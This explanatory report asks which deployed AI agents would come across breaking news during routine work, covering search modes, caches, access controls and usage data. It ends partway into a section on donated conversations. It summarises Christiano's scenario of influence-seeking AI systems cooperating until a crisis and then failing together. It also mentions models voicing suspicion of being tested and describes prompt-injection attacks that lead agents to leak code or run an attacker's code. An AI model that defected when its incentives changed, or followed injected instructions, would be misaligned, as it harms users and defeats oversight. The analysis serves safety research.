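# Which deployed AI agents would encounter breaking news during routine tasks

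## What does it take for an agent to encounter the news, and why does it matter?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, searching the web or sending messages. Companies now sell agents that write software, fill in web forms, update customer records and compile research. Much of this work is unrelated to current affairs, but an agent that looks up a software manual, or opens a mailbox to file an invoice, may come across a report of something that happened that morning.

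How many agents would encounter news of an event, and how soon, matters for AI safety because so many agents run on the same few models. If one of those models reacted badly to the news, every agent built on it might do the same. But the agents wouldn't all learn of the event at once, and if some learned of it well before others, people might notice the first bad reactions in time to do something about the rest.

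### Models, tools and harnesses

By itself, a language model only takes in text or images and produces text. To search the web, it writes a request in an agreed format. Software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Each use of a tool in this way is called a tool call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the resulting cycle for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which gathers context, takes action and verifies the result, using tool calls at every stage.

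The harness is the software around the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists the loop, tools, context management and guardrails among its parts. The harness also supplies standing instructions, so it largely determines whether an agent can search and when it should. The context is everything available to the model at a given moment, including the user's request, any open files and whatever the tools returned. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model's context limit as a million tokens (fragments of words), enough for several novels. A session is one continuous run of an agent on a user's work, and the harness normally clears the context when the session ends.

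Some people use the word "agent" more loosely than this, and others more strictly. The programmer Simon Willison complains in *Building effective agents* that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. He prefers one by two Anthropic engineers, in which an agent's model directs its own process and chooses its tools, while a workflow follows steps a programmer set in advance. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. Each of the 30 widely used products it catalogues had to manage at least three tool calls on its own, choose among its tools and have write access to a computer. A chat assistant that can only search the web would fail that test, yet it can read the news as easily as any of the 30. The broad definition is therefore better for estimating exposure to news, and the strict one for judging how much harm an exposed agent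 could do.

### Why news has to arrive through the context

A developer trains a model on text collected up to some date, the training cutoff, and ordinary use afterwards does not change what the model learned. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 with training data that ended in June. The other models that Anthropic lists beside it have knowledge cutoffs of May 2026, January 2026 and February 2025, so agents that start work on the same morning can have knowledge that ends sixteen months apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. A model's training data can also extend past its listed knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* reports training data up to July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model with the February 2025 cutoff.

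None of this helps with an event that happened today, because it came after every model's training cutoff. Until developers release models trained on newer data, text in the context is a model's only source of information about the event. Fable 5.1 was released at least two months after its training data ended, which suggests roughly how long this can last.

Within hours of US forces capturing the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The version *Wired* used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, reports that the center asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely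 to have retrained the model in two days, so the center blames inconsistent use of the search tool rather than old data itself.

A lack of information in the first hours seems unlikely to explain the mistake, since the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, relays that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make it. It is harder to rule out that OpenAI adjusted the product between the two tests, and two answers can't show how often the tool would have failed. Either way, a model's behaviour can depend on events after its training, once news of them reaches its context. In this case the dependence was harmless and was what users wanted.

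### The worry about correlated failure

The fear that many AI systems might go wrong together is older than today's agents. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a version that people still cite in *What failure looks like*. He argues that training tries many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system whose real aim is to gain influence would also score well, because doing good work is a sensible way to get influence. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems.

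If it did, these systems would at first be useful and look harmless. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company takes the money and disappears. People would deal with these failures one at a time, and if they dealt with the small ones well, they might never get a medium-sized warning. Meanwhile they would hand over more and more work to machines, until they could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A system that cares about influence would then gain more from its position after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate.

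*What failure looks like* places the likely moment of failure in a period of unusual vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail in response to the shock. Their failure makes the shock larger and moves conditions further from anything in the training data, so more systems fail. Frightened people make matters worse. People can't correct course afterwards because they can't get rid of the influence-seeking systems.

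Systems in this story fail in two ways, and only one depends on the news. Brittle systems fail because their inputs have become strange. A collapse in deliveries can disrupt an automated warehouse even if the warehouse system receives no news. A system that changes sides because its incentives have changed needs information about that change. An agent that is formatting a spreadsheet when a war breaks out has, as far as its context shows, the same incentives as the day before. Christiano leaves open how each system would get this information. It could do so through exposure, meaning that text reporting the event arrives in the agent's context. Activation means that the agent then changes its behaviour because of what it has learned.

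Activation can happen without a hidden aim if a model handles an unfamiliar situation in a way its developer never saw in testing. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, though it rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

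A reaction in one agent might carry over to others, because many agents run on the same models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied depend on just three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. They say this creates "potential single points of failure", and their examples include outages and safety lapses. They also see an advantage, since evaluators have only a handful of models to understand. The dependence is less strict than this suggests, because nine of the 30 products let customers choose among several companies' models.

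Copies of one model do tend to err together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared agents' mistakes on forecasting questions and found a correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model, against 0.40 between agents on different ones. A standard formula turns such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent forecasters that N agents are worth:

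N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This comes to about 1.4 for ten agents on one model and about 2.2 for ten agents on different models. Some of the correlation must come from the questions, since every agent is more likely to get a hard question wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided that difficulty by looking only at questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly. On one leaderboard of 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Switching suppliers may therefore add less variety than one would hope.

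A higher figure, from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), deserves less weight. The paper reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and because the outcome is the same for every model, errors can correlate even when forecasts don't. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters guess around 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points, independently of each other and of the outcomes. Their errors would still correlate at 0.8.

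All of this evidence concerns answers to questions rather than what agents do after encountering news. Two agents running on the same model also work with different instructions, tools and material, any of which could change how they respond. Sharing a model makes a simultaneous reaction possible, but not necessarily likely.

### The chain from a task to the event

For an agent to be exposed through search, five things have to be true:

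1. The agent has a search or browsing tool.
2. It uses the tool during the session.
3. The query, or a page it opens, bears on the event.
4. The source already carries the event.
5. The text about the event enters the context.

The harness determines whether an agent has the tool it needs to encounter the news. Breeze, an agent builder from the software company HubSpot, works mainly on a firm's internal databases, while the five browser agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued are built to operate web pages. An agent that has the tool may still not use it, as the Maduro case showed. Live search uses computing power and adds delay, so, as CJR explains, chat platforms route each question automatically and search for only some of them. The companies do not disclose how the routing works. Perplexity, whose product also denied the capture, told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question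 as "likely fraud", which led the model to use less computation on the answer.

An agent that searches can still miss breaking news. Most queries are about something else. Some tools use cached search, which returns results from a stored index without fetching pages at the time of the task, and an index compiled yesterday contains nothing about this morning. When a page does include the story, the harness may cut the page short or pass only extracts to the model. Some harnesses also give the reading to helper agents called subagents, which Anthropic describes as running within a session and reporting only to the agent that started them. A subagent might read a page with the headline at the top and send back only the price it was looking for, so the parent agent would not encounter the news even though the subagent did.

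Suppose each of the five conditions holds half the time, given that the ones before it hold. None of them sounds like much of an obstacle. The chance that all five hold is

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/32,

or about 3%. The halves are placeholders, and measured search rates vary with the kind of agent.

Exposure can be much more likely when the news is major, because the probabilities of the links in the chain rise together. More users ask about the event, assistants search more readily, and more pages mention it, sooner and more prominently. If every link has a probability of four-fifths instead of a half, the overall probability rises from 3% to 33%. An agent that makes many searches in one session also gets several chances at the later links. An average over ordinary news could therefore badly understate exposure to a war or a disaster, the sort of event in Christiano's argument.

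Agents can also encounter news without searching for it. A user may paste an article into the conversation. Staufer and colleagues list six products whose deployed agents start work when a new email arrives or a database changes, with no person involved in the run. These are always-on agents, which run on a schedule or watch a source without anyone prompting them each time. If a colleague's email mentions the event, that text reaches the agent.

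An agent has sought exposure to news when its task is to find it, as when a user asks for the latest on an earthquake or for a daily news digest. It has incidental exposure when it comes across the news while doing something else, such as reading an email about a late shipment that mentions the earthquake, or a software tutorial with a headline about it on the same page. Records of what people ask assistants to do give a fair idea of sought exposure, which follows public interest in the event. Those records may not show incidental exposure at all, because it depends on what else is in the pages and messages that agents read for other purposes.

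### Ever exposed, or holding the news now

The share of agents exposed to the news can mean the share that has encountered it at any time since the event, or the share of sessions running now that have it in their context. For people the two are nearly the same, because someone who hears of a war remembers it. An agent usually forgets the news when its session ends. According to Anthropic, each Claude Code session "begins with a fresh context window", and only instruction files and some notes the agent has saved for itself carry over.

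If an agent runs ten sessions a day and one in a hundred sessions encounters the news, its exposure rate (the expected number of exposures per agent per day) is 0.1. In a large population of such agents, just under 10% would have encountered the news by the end of the first day, and that share would keep rising while the story stayed in circulation. The share of running sessions that contain the news would stay at 1% or less, because each new session starts without it.

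If a model would react as soon as it read the news, the share of agents ever exposed matters most, because each exposure is another chance of a reaction. A failure that needs many agents to act in the same hour depends on the share that still have the news in context or memory at that time. Memory can narrow the gap between the two shares. Claude Code saves notes from a user's corrections and preferences, and a story read in passing has no obvious place among them. A personal assistant that keeps a diary of its user's affairs might well record the story, and an always-on agent that keeps one session open for days could retain it for as long as it stays in the context.

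## What work do deployed agents do, and how should they be counted?

The share of agents that encounter the news depends on what counts as one agent. A company might buy one agent product for a thousand employees, who each start several sessions a day, and a single session can involve dozens of tool calls and many thousands of tokens. Researchers have counted all of these. Programming and related work is usually the largest field, but its share ranges from under a third to about nine-tenths across their counts. This variation matters because an agent that fixes code and one that answers email have different chances of coming across the news.

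### Products, users, sessions, tool calls and tokens

The AI Agent Index, a catalogue by Staufer and colleagues, gives each of its 30 products one entry, however many people use it. It shows what companies sell, but not how much work the agents do. A single product can also run on several models. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of agent runs on the code-hosting site GitHub, a single product, GitHub's Copilot agent, accounts for 98.8% of runs. Claude models ran 56.4% of the sessions and GPT models 17.5%, and the logs don't record a model for most of the rest. A fault in Claude could therefore affect more than half of these sessions but not the others, which a count of products would miss.

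An agent's share of AI use can be small when measured by users but large when measured by tokens. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares use of ChatGPT with use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. In the four weeks to 11 June 2026, fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the output tokens. On business accounts, the figures were 17.3% of users and 63.3% of tokens.

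Output tokens are an awkward measure of exposure because agents encounter news in the text they read, not the text they write. Counting output tokens also gives more weight to bigger tasks. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that a typical work conversation about building an app uses more than three times the median number of tokens, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. Building one app therefore counts as much as fifteen explanations.

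The comparison also treats ChatGPT as a non-agent, which Johnston and colleagues admit is a simplification. In one week of June, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns (a turn is one user message and the work that follows it) used at least one tool, compared with 60.3% of Codex turns. Because so few personal users are on Codex, ChatGPT chats may well account for more of the tool-using turns on personal accounts than Codex does.

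One user can also run several agents at once. At some point that week, about a third of Codex users outside OpenAI ran at least two at once. Inside OpenAI, 28.6% ran five or more.

Sessions are a more relevant unit for measuring exposure, because the harness normally clears the context when a session ends. But sessions vary greatly in length. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of programming sessions from volunteers' public projects, had reached about 18,000 sessions, 230,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls by September 2026, or roughly 13 prompts and 110 tool calls per session. The average in *AgentLogs* is 45.6 tool calls per session.

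### How long coding sessions dominate a count

In a hypothetical set of ten sessions, nine involve a customer-service agent that looks up an order, checks the returns policy and sends a reply, making three tool calls each time. In the tenth, a coding agent makes 46 calls, about the GitHub average. Coding is 10% of the sessions but 63% of the tool calls (46 of 73).

Now suppose that 5% of customer-service sessions and 1% of coding sessions would encounter a certain piece of news. (Both figures are invented.) The share of all sessions exposed is

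0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 1% = 4.6%.

Someone who took the mix of work from the tool calls would get

0.37 × 5% + 0.63 × 1% ≈ 2.5%.

The right figure for the share of sessions that would encounter the news is 4.6%. The lower figure gives the coding session extra weight for each file it opens and test it runs, although most of those steps could not expose it to the news.

An estimate of the share of agents that have the news at a given moment needs to weight sessions by how long they run, because a ten-hour session is twenty times as likely as a half-hour session to be under way at a randomly chosen time. Few sources report agent work in hours. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day. By mid-August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says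 Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day a human researcher worked.

### Anthropic's sample of a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a wide range of businesses. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, drawn from the company's public API, which other firms' software uses to send requests to Claude. The researchers studied single tool calls because they could not reliably group a customer's separate requests into sessions.

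The researchers had Claude classify each call using the standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. Claude could also answer "not inferable". Because of privacy constraints, the researchers couldn't read the records, so they checked the classifications against internal data where possible.

Software engineering made up nearly 50% of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. The other half of the calls must therefore be spread across many small fields or include many that Claude couldn't classify. Small fields can still matter a good deal for exposure to news. Anthropic's examples include agents that monitor email and alert staff to urgent messages, and agents that trade cryptocurrency on their own. An email monitor reads whatever people send, and a trading agent has an obvious use for news.

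With a sample this large, random error is under half a percentage point. The bigger problem is the unit. Anthropic acknowledges that sampling by tool call overrepresents work with many steps in a row, and gives repeated file edits as its example. The size of the effect is easy to work out in principle. If coding accounts for half of all tool calls, and the average coding session has k times as many calls as the average session of other kinds, then coding accounts for

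1 / (k + 1)

of sessions. When k is 3, that is a quarter. With the numbers in the ten-session example, k is about 15 and the share falls to 6%. Anthropic can't supply k for its API, since it can't link the calls into sessions. "Nearly 50%" is therefore compatible with coding agents being a small minority of the sessions that run on Claude.

The sample also covers only one company's models and mixes real work with tests. Several of the riskiest groups of calls look like security evaluations, and Anthropic can't tell whether a trade that Claude ordered ever took place. Jobs are no easier to count than sessions. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), Claude Code breaks programming work into smaller API calls, which the company's classifier labels as distinct tasks. This matters more for ranking individual tasks than for separating software from everything else.

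### The tools that developers install

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studies the tools that developers publish for agents. Most large developers of agents support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024 for connecting agents to other software. A developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which gives agents access to, for example, a calendar, a database or a web browser. Each server offers one or more tools, such as one that reads a file and another that edits it, and any agent that supports MCP can use them.

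Stein searched GitHub and a registry called Smithery and found 73,338 possible servers. He removed duplicates, projects with no GitHub stars and entries that Claude judged not to be real servers, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published up to February 2026. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools. He also obtained download counts for 3,854 of the servers from the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. Servers mainly for software and IT accounted for 90% of those downloads. Business management, finance and customer service accounted for 18% of the tools but only 5% of the downloads.

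Stein also sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because general-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer became more widespread.

The word "action" is misleading as a guide to news exposure, because an agent that clicks through a website also reads it. By contrast, 95% of perception tool downloads were for tools limited to a particular source, such as one company's data. The move towards browser tools has probably given agents more contact with the open web.

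Stein gives no separate figure for web search or browsing, but his percentages allow a rough estimate. Perception tools made up 31.7% of downloads over the whole period. If 5% of those could reach open environments such as the web, dedicated search and reading tools would be about 1.6% of all downloads. This could easily be too low, because Stein told Claude to treat access through one company's interface as constrained, and Claude may have classified some search engines that way. Human reviewers agreed with Claude on whether environments were open or constrained only 72% of the time.

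Browser tools belong to a much larger group, action tools on general-purpose servers. These servers accounted for 45.4% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads involved action tools, so the group made up about 43% of all downloads. It also includes tools that run code or manage files anywhere on a computer, so browser tools alone could account for a far smaller share.

A download records only that a person or an automatic script installed a server. An agent might call that server ten thousand times or never. A company that starts its agents on fresh virtual machines every morning can download the same server every day, while one that keeps a stored copy is counted only once. Download counts also leave out remote servers and connectors built into chat products. Stein warns that downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out. As a check, he looked at Smithery's own usage counts from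 January to August 2025, in which IT tools had 80% of uses, compared with 90% of downloads in his main data.

The measured rise in action tools partly depends on how finely developers divide their tools, because Stein treats one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. A browser server with separate tools for clicking, typing and scrolling adds three action uses each time somebody installs it. The trend also depends on very few servers, with 13 accounting for 79.3% of the downloads from the JavaScript registry.

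### The same question in other counts

Stein's paper compares several usage studies by the share of activity that falls under computing and mathematical occupations. One is *State of AI* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

| Unit and population | Computing and mathematical work |
|---|---|
| Queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent (July–October 2025) | 30% |
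| Use of Claude's API (November 2025) | 52% |
| Tokens passing through OpenRouter (May–November 2025) | 58% |
| Published MCP tools (to February 2026) | 66% |
| Downloads of MCP tools (to February 2026) | 92% |

These differences reflect the products as well as the units, since people use browser agents and APIs for different things. In the Claude API data, office and administrative work ranks second at 15%, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's finding that no field besides software exceeded a few percent of tool calls. Broad occupational categories probably explain part of the gap, and office tasks that need few tool calls could explain some of the rest.

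Surveys of organisations give a different picture. Stein cites one in which 69 practitioners said what they had deployed agents for. Technology came first with 48%, followed by finance and banking with 44% and corporate services with 42%; respondents could evidently give more than one answer. A bank with one modest agent counts as much in such a survey as a software firm with thousands, so finance can be common among organisations while accounting for a small share of tool calls.

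More recent data show agents spreading beyond programmers. Weekly users of Codex increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and Johnston and colleagues found faster growth among people who don't mainly use it for software. They classified each user by the kind of request that user made most often. Their categories add up to about two-thirds developers on business accounts and nearly three-fifths on personal ones. Students, teachers and academics were 7% of personal users.

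Software is even less prominent outside programming tools. In spring 2026 data, Anthropic found that code and technical work made up only about a sixth of what conversations produced in its chat product and Cowork, its agent for office work. Written documents made up about a third, and so did explanations, advice and other conversational answers.

None of these task counts measures incidental exposure to news. Johnston and colleagues classified requests by the outcome the user wanted and deliberately ignored the tools the agent used, so a request to repair a program counts as programming even if the agent searches the web while doing it.

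### Agents that no source counts

Many agents belong to companies that built them for their own use. The AI Agent Index includes only products that are open to the public, work off the shelf and aren't specific to one field, so it would exclude an insurer's in-house agent for handling claims. Stein's data also omit private tools. If the insurer's agent runs on a commercial model, its tool calls pass through the model provider's API, but the provider may see little of the system around them, and outsiders learn only what the provider publishes. Outsiders also rely on AI companies to publish data about their own internal agents. The figure of 3.1 agent workdays is public because OpenAI released it.

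Open-weight models are harder to count because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, so no provider receives the requests. OpenRouter has data on open models only when customers reach them through its service. A locally run agent might download an MCP server and so appear in Stein's figures, but the download wouldn't show which model the agent used. Chinese services are another large gap, because the research that Stein reviewed relies mainly on American platforms, and his own geographical data come from a registry with mostly Western users.

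Scheduled and automated runs are also missing from some of the best session data. Johnston and colleagues left out non-interactive turns, such as those in batch scripts, when they measured how long agents run. A separate Anthropic analysis of Claude Code covers only interactive sessions, about 400,000 of them from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An always-on agent that checks a mailbox overnight would not be in either dataset, though it could receive news of an event before its owner woke up.

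## Which agents are permitted to reach live content?

An agent that can search the web may still be unable to reach live content, because it can search only cached content or because its harness lets it open only a few approved sites. Companies set default limits on the agents they sell, and users and administrators can change many of these limits. OpenAI's defaults alone range from no internet access to live search of the whole web, so a count of agents with a search tool would overstate how many could learn of an event within an hour.

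### Levels of access

| Level of access | What the agent can fetch | Could news from an hour ago get through? |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing | No |
| Allow-list of domains | Live pages on approved sites | Only if an approved site carries it |
| Cached search | Stored copies of pages | Only if the index already includes it |
| Search with restricted page fetching | Live search results, but only approved pages | Yes, at least in the lines of text under a search result |
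| Live search | Live results and pages | Yes |
| Full browser | Nearly any page its user could open | Yes |

These answers cover only what an agent fetches from the web. An agent with no network access can still receive news in a user's message or an uploaded file.

An allow-list can give an agent access to news of one event but not another. OpenAI's developer documentation includes an example search filter that permits five medical sites, including those of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An agent with that filter might read about a new epidemic within hours but would probably never come across news of a coup.

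### Codex, from offline to live

OpenAI's Codex can operate at almost any of these levels, depending on where it runs and what its user has chosen. Codex cloud carries out tasks on OpenAI's machines in two phases. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that setup scripts first install the software the task needs, with full internet access, and the agent then works with internet access off by default. The setup downloads are as current as their sources, so a news item could in principle reach the agent, but only if it were in a software package or its documentation and the agent opened that file.

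A user can turn on internet access for a cloud environment, either for every site or for a list of sites. OpenAI's ready-made list has 71 domains, mostly places to download software or read about it, and no news outlets. It includes github.com, where people can post about anything, and google.com, whose pages could show headlines. The user can also limit the agent to the kinds of web request that normally fetch data rather than send it. This makes it harder for the agent to leak a company's code, but the agent could still load pages with headlines.

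According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, when Codex runs on a user's own computer, its commands run in a sandbox, a restricted area enforced by the operating system, and have no network access by default. If a command needs the network, Codex asks the user for approval. The user can delegate these approvals to a second agent, which may allow low-risk and medium-risk requests, so Codex could load a live page without a person having approved it.

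A setting separate from these rules controls the web search tool, which OpenAI turned on by default for local tasks in January 2026. OpenAI's *Config basics* describes the default mode as cached, with results from an index that OpenAI maintains. A local agent whose commands can't reach any website can therefore still read web text that is in the index. Under the defaults, such an agent is more likely to encounter news than a cloud agent doing the same job with the same model.

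In June 2026, OpenAI added a mode between cached and live search. *Indexed Web Search*, a blog post by Vaughan based on OpenAI's release notes and code, explains that this "indexed" mode sends queries to the live web but opens only pages that OpenAI's servers approve. Users can't add pages to the approved set. The search results are current, despite the mode's name, so an agent could learn of an earthquake from the text under a link even if it couldn't open the article. Cached search is still the default, so users have to select indexed mode themselves.

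Codex searches the live web if the user chooses that mode or gives the agent full access, which removes the sandbox and the approval prompts. The code history in *Agent IDE*, a copy of Codex, shows that OpenAI made full access switch search to live in January 2026, unless the user has explicitly set another mode. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration*, warns that the switch happens silently. A user who grants full access to avoid the approval prompts may unintentionally give the agent access to the latest news.

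In the ChatGPT desktop app, users must enable full access in the settings before it appears in the menu, according to OpenAI's *Permission modes*. Automated runs may get full access more easily. Codex's sandbox may not work inside containers, the isolated environments in which many companies run software. In that case, OpenAI advises letting the container provide the isolation and running Codex inside it with full access. Unless the company also sets a search mode, that agent will have live search.

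The cached default is probably still in place. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* listed it in the spring. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects OpenAI's announcements, shows no change to it in releases from 29 October to 18 November, though a few entries give no details. The same notes mention a browser inside the Codex app, so some programming sessions can open live pages regardless of their search mode.

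Codex also has a memory feature, off by default, that carries information from one session to later ones. When a user turns it on, sessions that searched the web contribute to it unless the user excludes them, so a headline the agent read in one session could reappear in another.

### Search tools for developers

Developers who build agents with OpenAI's Agents API can add a search tool, which searches the live web unless they pick cached mode. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation explains that an agent without the tool has no built-in search, and that asking for a search in the prompt doesn't turn it on. In the Responses API, a more general way to send requests to OpenAI's models, the search tool also searches the live web by default.

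Some older search options are harder to restrict. The preview version of OpenAI's search tool ignores an instruction to use only cached results. The search models in Chat Completions, an earlier interface, search the web before every reply.

Most custom agents built on these tools probably have either no search or live search, because cached search takes an extra decision. An insurer's claims agent, for example, may not need the web. If its developers added search so it could check repair prices, it could also find a report of a flood from the past hour.

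Other companies' tools are also optional. AWS's *Web Search* describes one on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. A developer has to add it to the request, and the account needs permission to use it. Each Amazon region runs its own search and shares no queries or index data with the others. News could reach Oregon's index before Ohio's, so copies of the same agent in the two regions could get different results.

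Anthropic's search tool gives Claude "direct access to real-time web content", according to a copy of the tool's documentation on Traces, a site with records of agent sessions. But the model may not see the live content a tool fetches. *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude can now write and run code to filter search results before they reach its context.

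GitHub (2026) offers web search in Copilot Chat on its website and suggests asking about current events as a way to try it. Several GPT models use their own built-in search, while other models use Microsoft's Bing. The feature is a preview for paying subscribers, and organisations have to opt in. The announcement covers the chat assistant, which is separate from the Copilot agent that accounts for nearly all the runs in *AgentLogs*.

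### Controls for organisations

A company's administrator can forbid live search in Codex, even for users who have given their agents full access, and still allow cached search, according to *cloud-requirements*, a part of the Codex code. If a user picks a forbidden mode, Codex switches to a permitted one and notifies the user, as described in OpenAI's *Managed configuration*.

Administrators can also set different rules for different groups. Vaughan gives the example of live search for research teams and cached search for teams that work on production systems. Agents at the same company, running on the same model, could then encounter news of an event hours apart.

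ChatGPT has similar controls for workspaces, the shared accounts that organisations manage. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a configuration that restricts ChatGPT to indexed and stored pages. This configuration is available to certain business, education, healthcare and government customers, and some regulated workspaces have it by default. Users may see no sign that it is on. Results may not include when OpenAI stored a page, so a model could easily mistake yesterday's account of a fast-moving event for the latest one.

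Offline search doesn't by itself cut off connected apps, so an assistant could still learn of the event from its user's email.

Lockdown Mode, a stricter ChatGPT setting, limits browsing to cached content so that no live requests leave OpenAI's network, according to the company's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. It also disables or restricts agent mode and Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long investigations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that search results in this mode may be limited, unavailable or out of date. OpenAI first offered the mode to organisations. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* reports that the company began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, in June 2026. Eligible users may not have turned it on, and those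 who want current information have a good reason not to.

### Security is the main reason for the limits

OpenAI introduced most of these limits to protect users from malicious instructions and data leaks. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that an agent is likely to read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug described on GitHub. The description includes an instruction to run a script that supposedly reproduces the bug, but the script sends an attacker's server the latest change to the user's code.

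Cached search offers some protection because the agent doesn't fetch arbitrary live pages, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. Vaughan cites a May 2026 case in which the security firm Cymulate showed that a crafted web page could lead Codex to run an attacker's code on a Windows computer.

Lockdown Mode targets a later stage of the attack. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that the feature limits outgoing requests that could carry sensitive data to an attacker, and that malicious instructions could still appear in a cached page or an uploaded file. A news report could get in the same way. Even a filter that removed every malicious instruction would let a headline through, because a headline looks nothing like an attack.

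The delay to news is therefore a side effect, and users dislike it. Programmers, for example, want to know about software released that morning. Indexed mode gives them fresh results while keeping some of the protection against prompt injection. If security engineers find a good enough defence against prompt injection, they will have little reason to restrict agents to old results, and any safety benefit from slower exposure to news will end when the restriction does.

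### How long can a cache hold news back?

A cache delays exposure only until the index includes the story. OpenAI doesn't publish a refresh time for Codex's index. For offline search in ChatGPT, which may or may not use the same index, OpenAI says some content may update quickly, but it doesn't guarantee a schedule for any particular URL. The timing depends on how popular a page is and whether the site allows automated copying, among other things. New and rarely visited pages are more likely to be missing.

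Vaughan writes that Codex's index "may lag by hours or days", but gives no measurements and is discussing software documentation. The index may well refresh a major news site's front page sooner, because the site is far more popular than the manual for an obscure software library.

A big story would probably get into the index faster than the refresh time of a typical page suggests, because so many pages carry it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that OpenAI copies every page once a day. A story on one page would wait 12 hours on average. If k pages carried the story from the start, and OpenAI copied them at independent, random times, the average wait for the first copy would be

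24 / (k + 1) hours.

This comes to 4 hours for five pages and about 28 minutes for fifty. Real news sites don't all publish at once, and a search would still have to return one of the copied pages. Even so, an index refreshed daily could include news of a war within an hour but not include a minor story until the next day.

If a million agents share a cached index, none of them can find the event through search until the index includes it, and then all of them can. Agents with live search could encounter the event earlier, so people might see how some of them reacted before the agents using the cached index had access to the news. How useful that would be depends on the length of the delay, which could be under an hour for a major event.

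### How many users change the defaults?

OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the share of Codex sessions that run with each search mode. This share could be one of the main factors in Codex's exposure to news in the first hours after an event, because until the index has the story, only sessions with live or indexed search can find it through search. If these make up 1% of sessions, early exposure through search will be a thirtieth of what it would be at 30%, assuming they search equally often in both cases.

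People who change the defaults are unlikely to be typical users. Approval prompts are most annoying to someone running several agents at once, so full access may be more common among heavy users, whose agents account for a large share of sessions. In that case, the share of sessions with live search would be higher than the share of users who had turned it on. Large companies could lower the share of sessions with live search by forbidding it.

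Add-ons also complicate the count, because an agent whose own search tool uses cached results may still reach live pages if a user connects an MCP server that operates a browser. General-purpose tools of this kind have become more common, according to Stein's download data. Companies can restrict Codex to approved MCP servers, but OpenAI's documentation has no figure for how many do.

Codex's settings are also a poor guide to coding agents from other companies. For instance, GitHub and its customers set the network rules for GitHub's Copilot agent, even when it runs on a Claude or GPT model.

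## How often do chat assistants search the web?

Chat assistants answer most messages without searching the web, even when they have a search tool. In conversations that people donated to researchers, four assistants searched on 2.6% to 6.1% of turns. Those averages include conversations going back several years, and ChatGPT's rate in 2026 was probably well above them. How often an assistant searches depends on the topic, the model and the instructions in its harness. The company that runs the assistant can change the model or the instructions for all users within days.

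### Donated conversations

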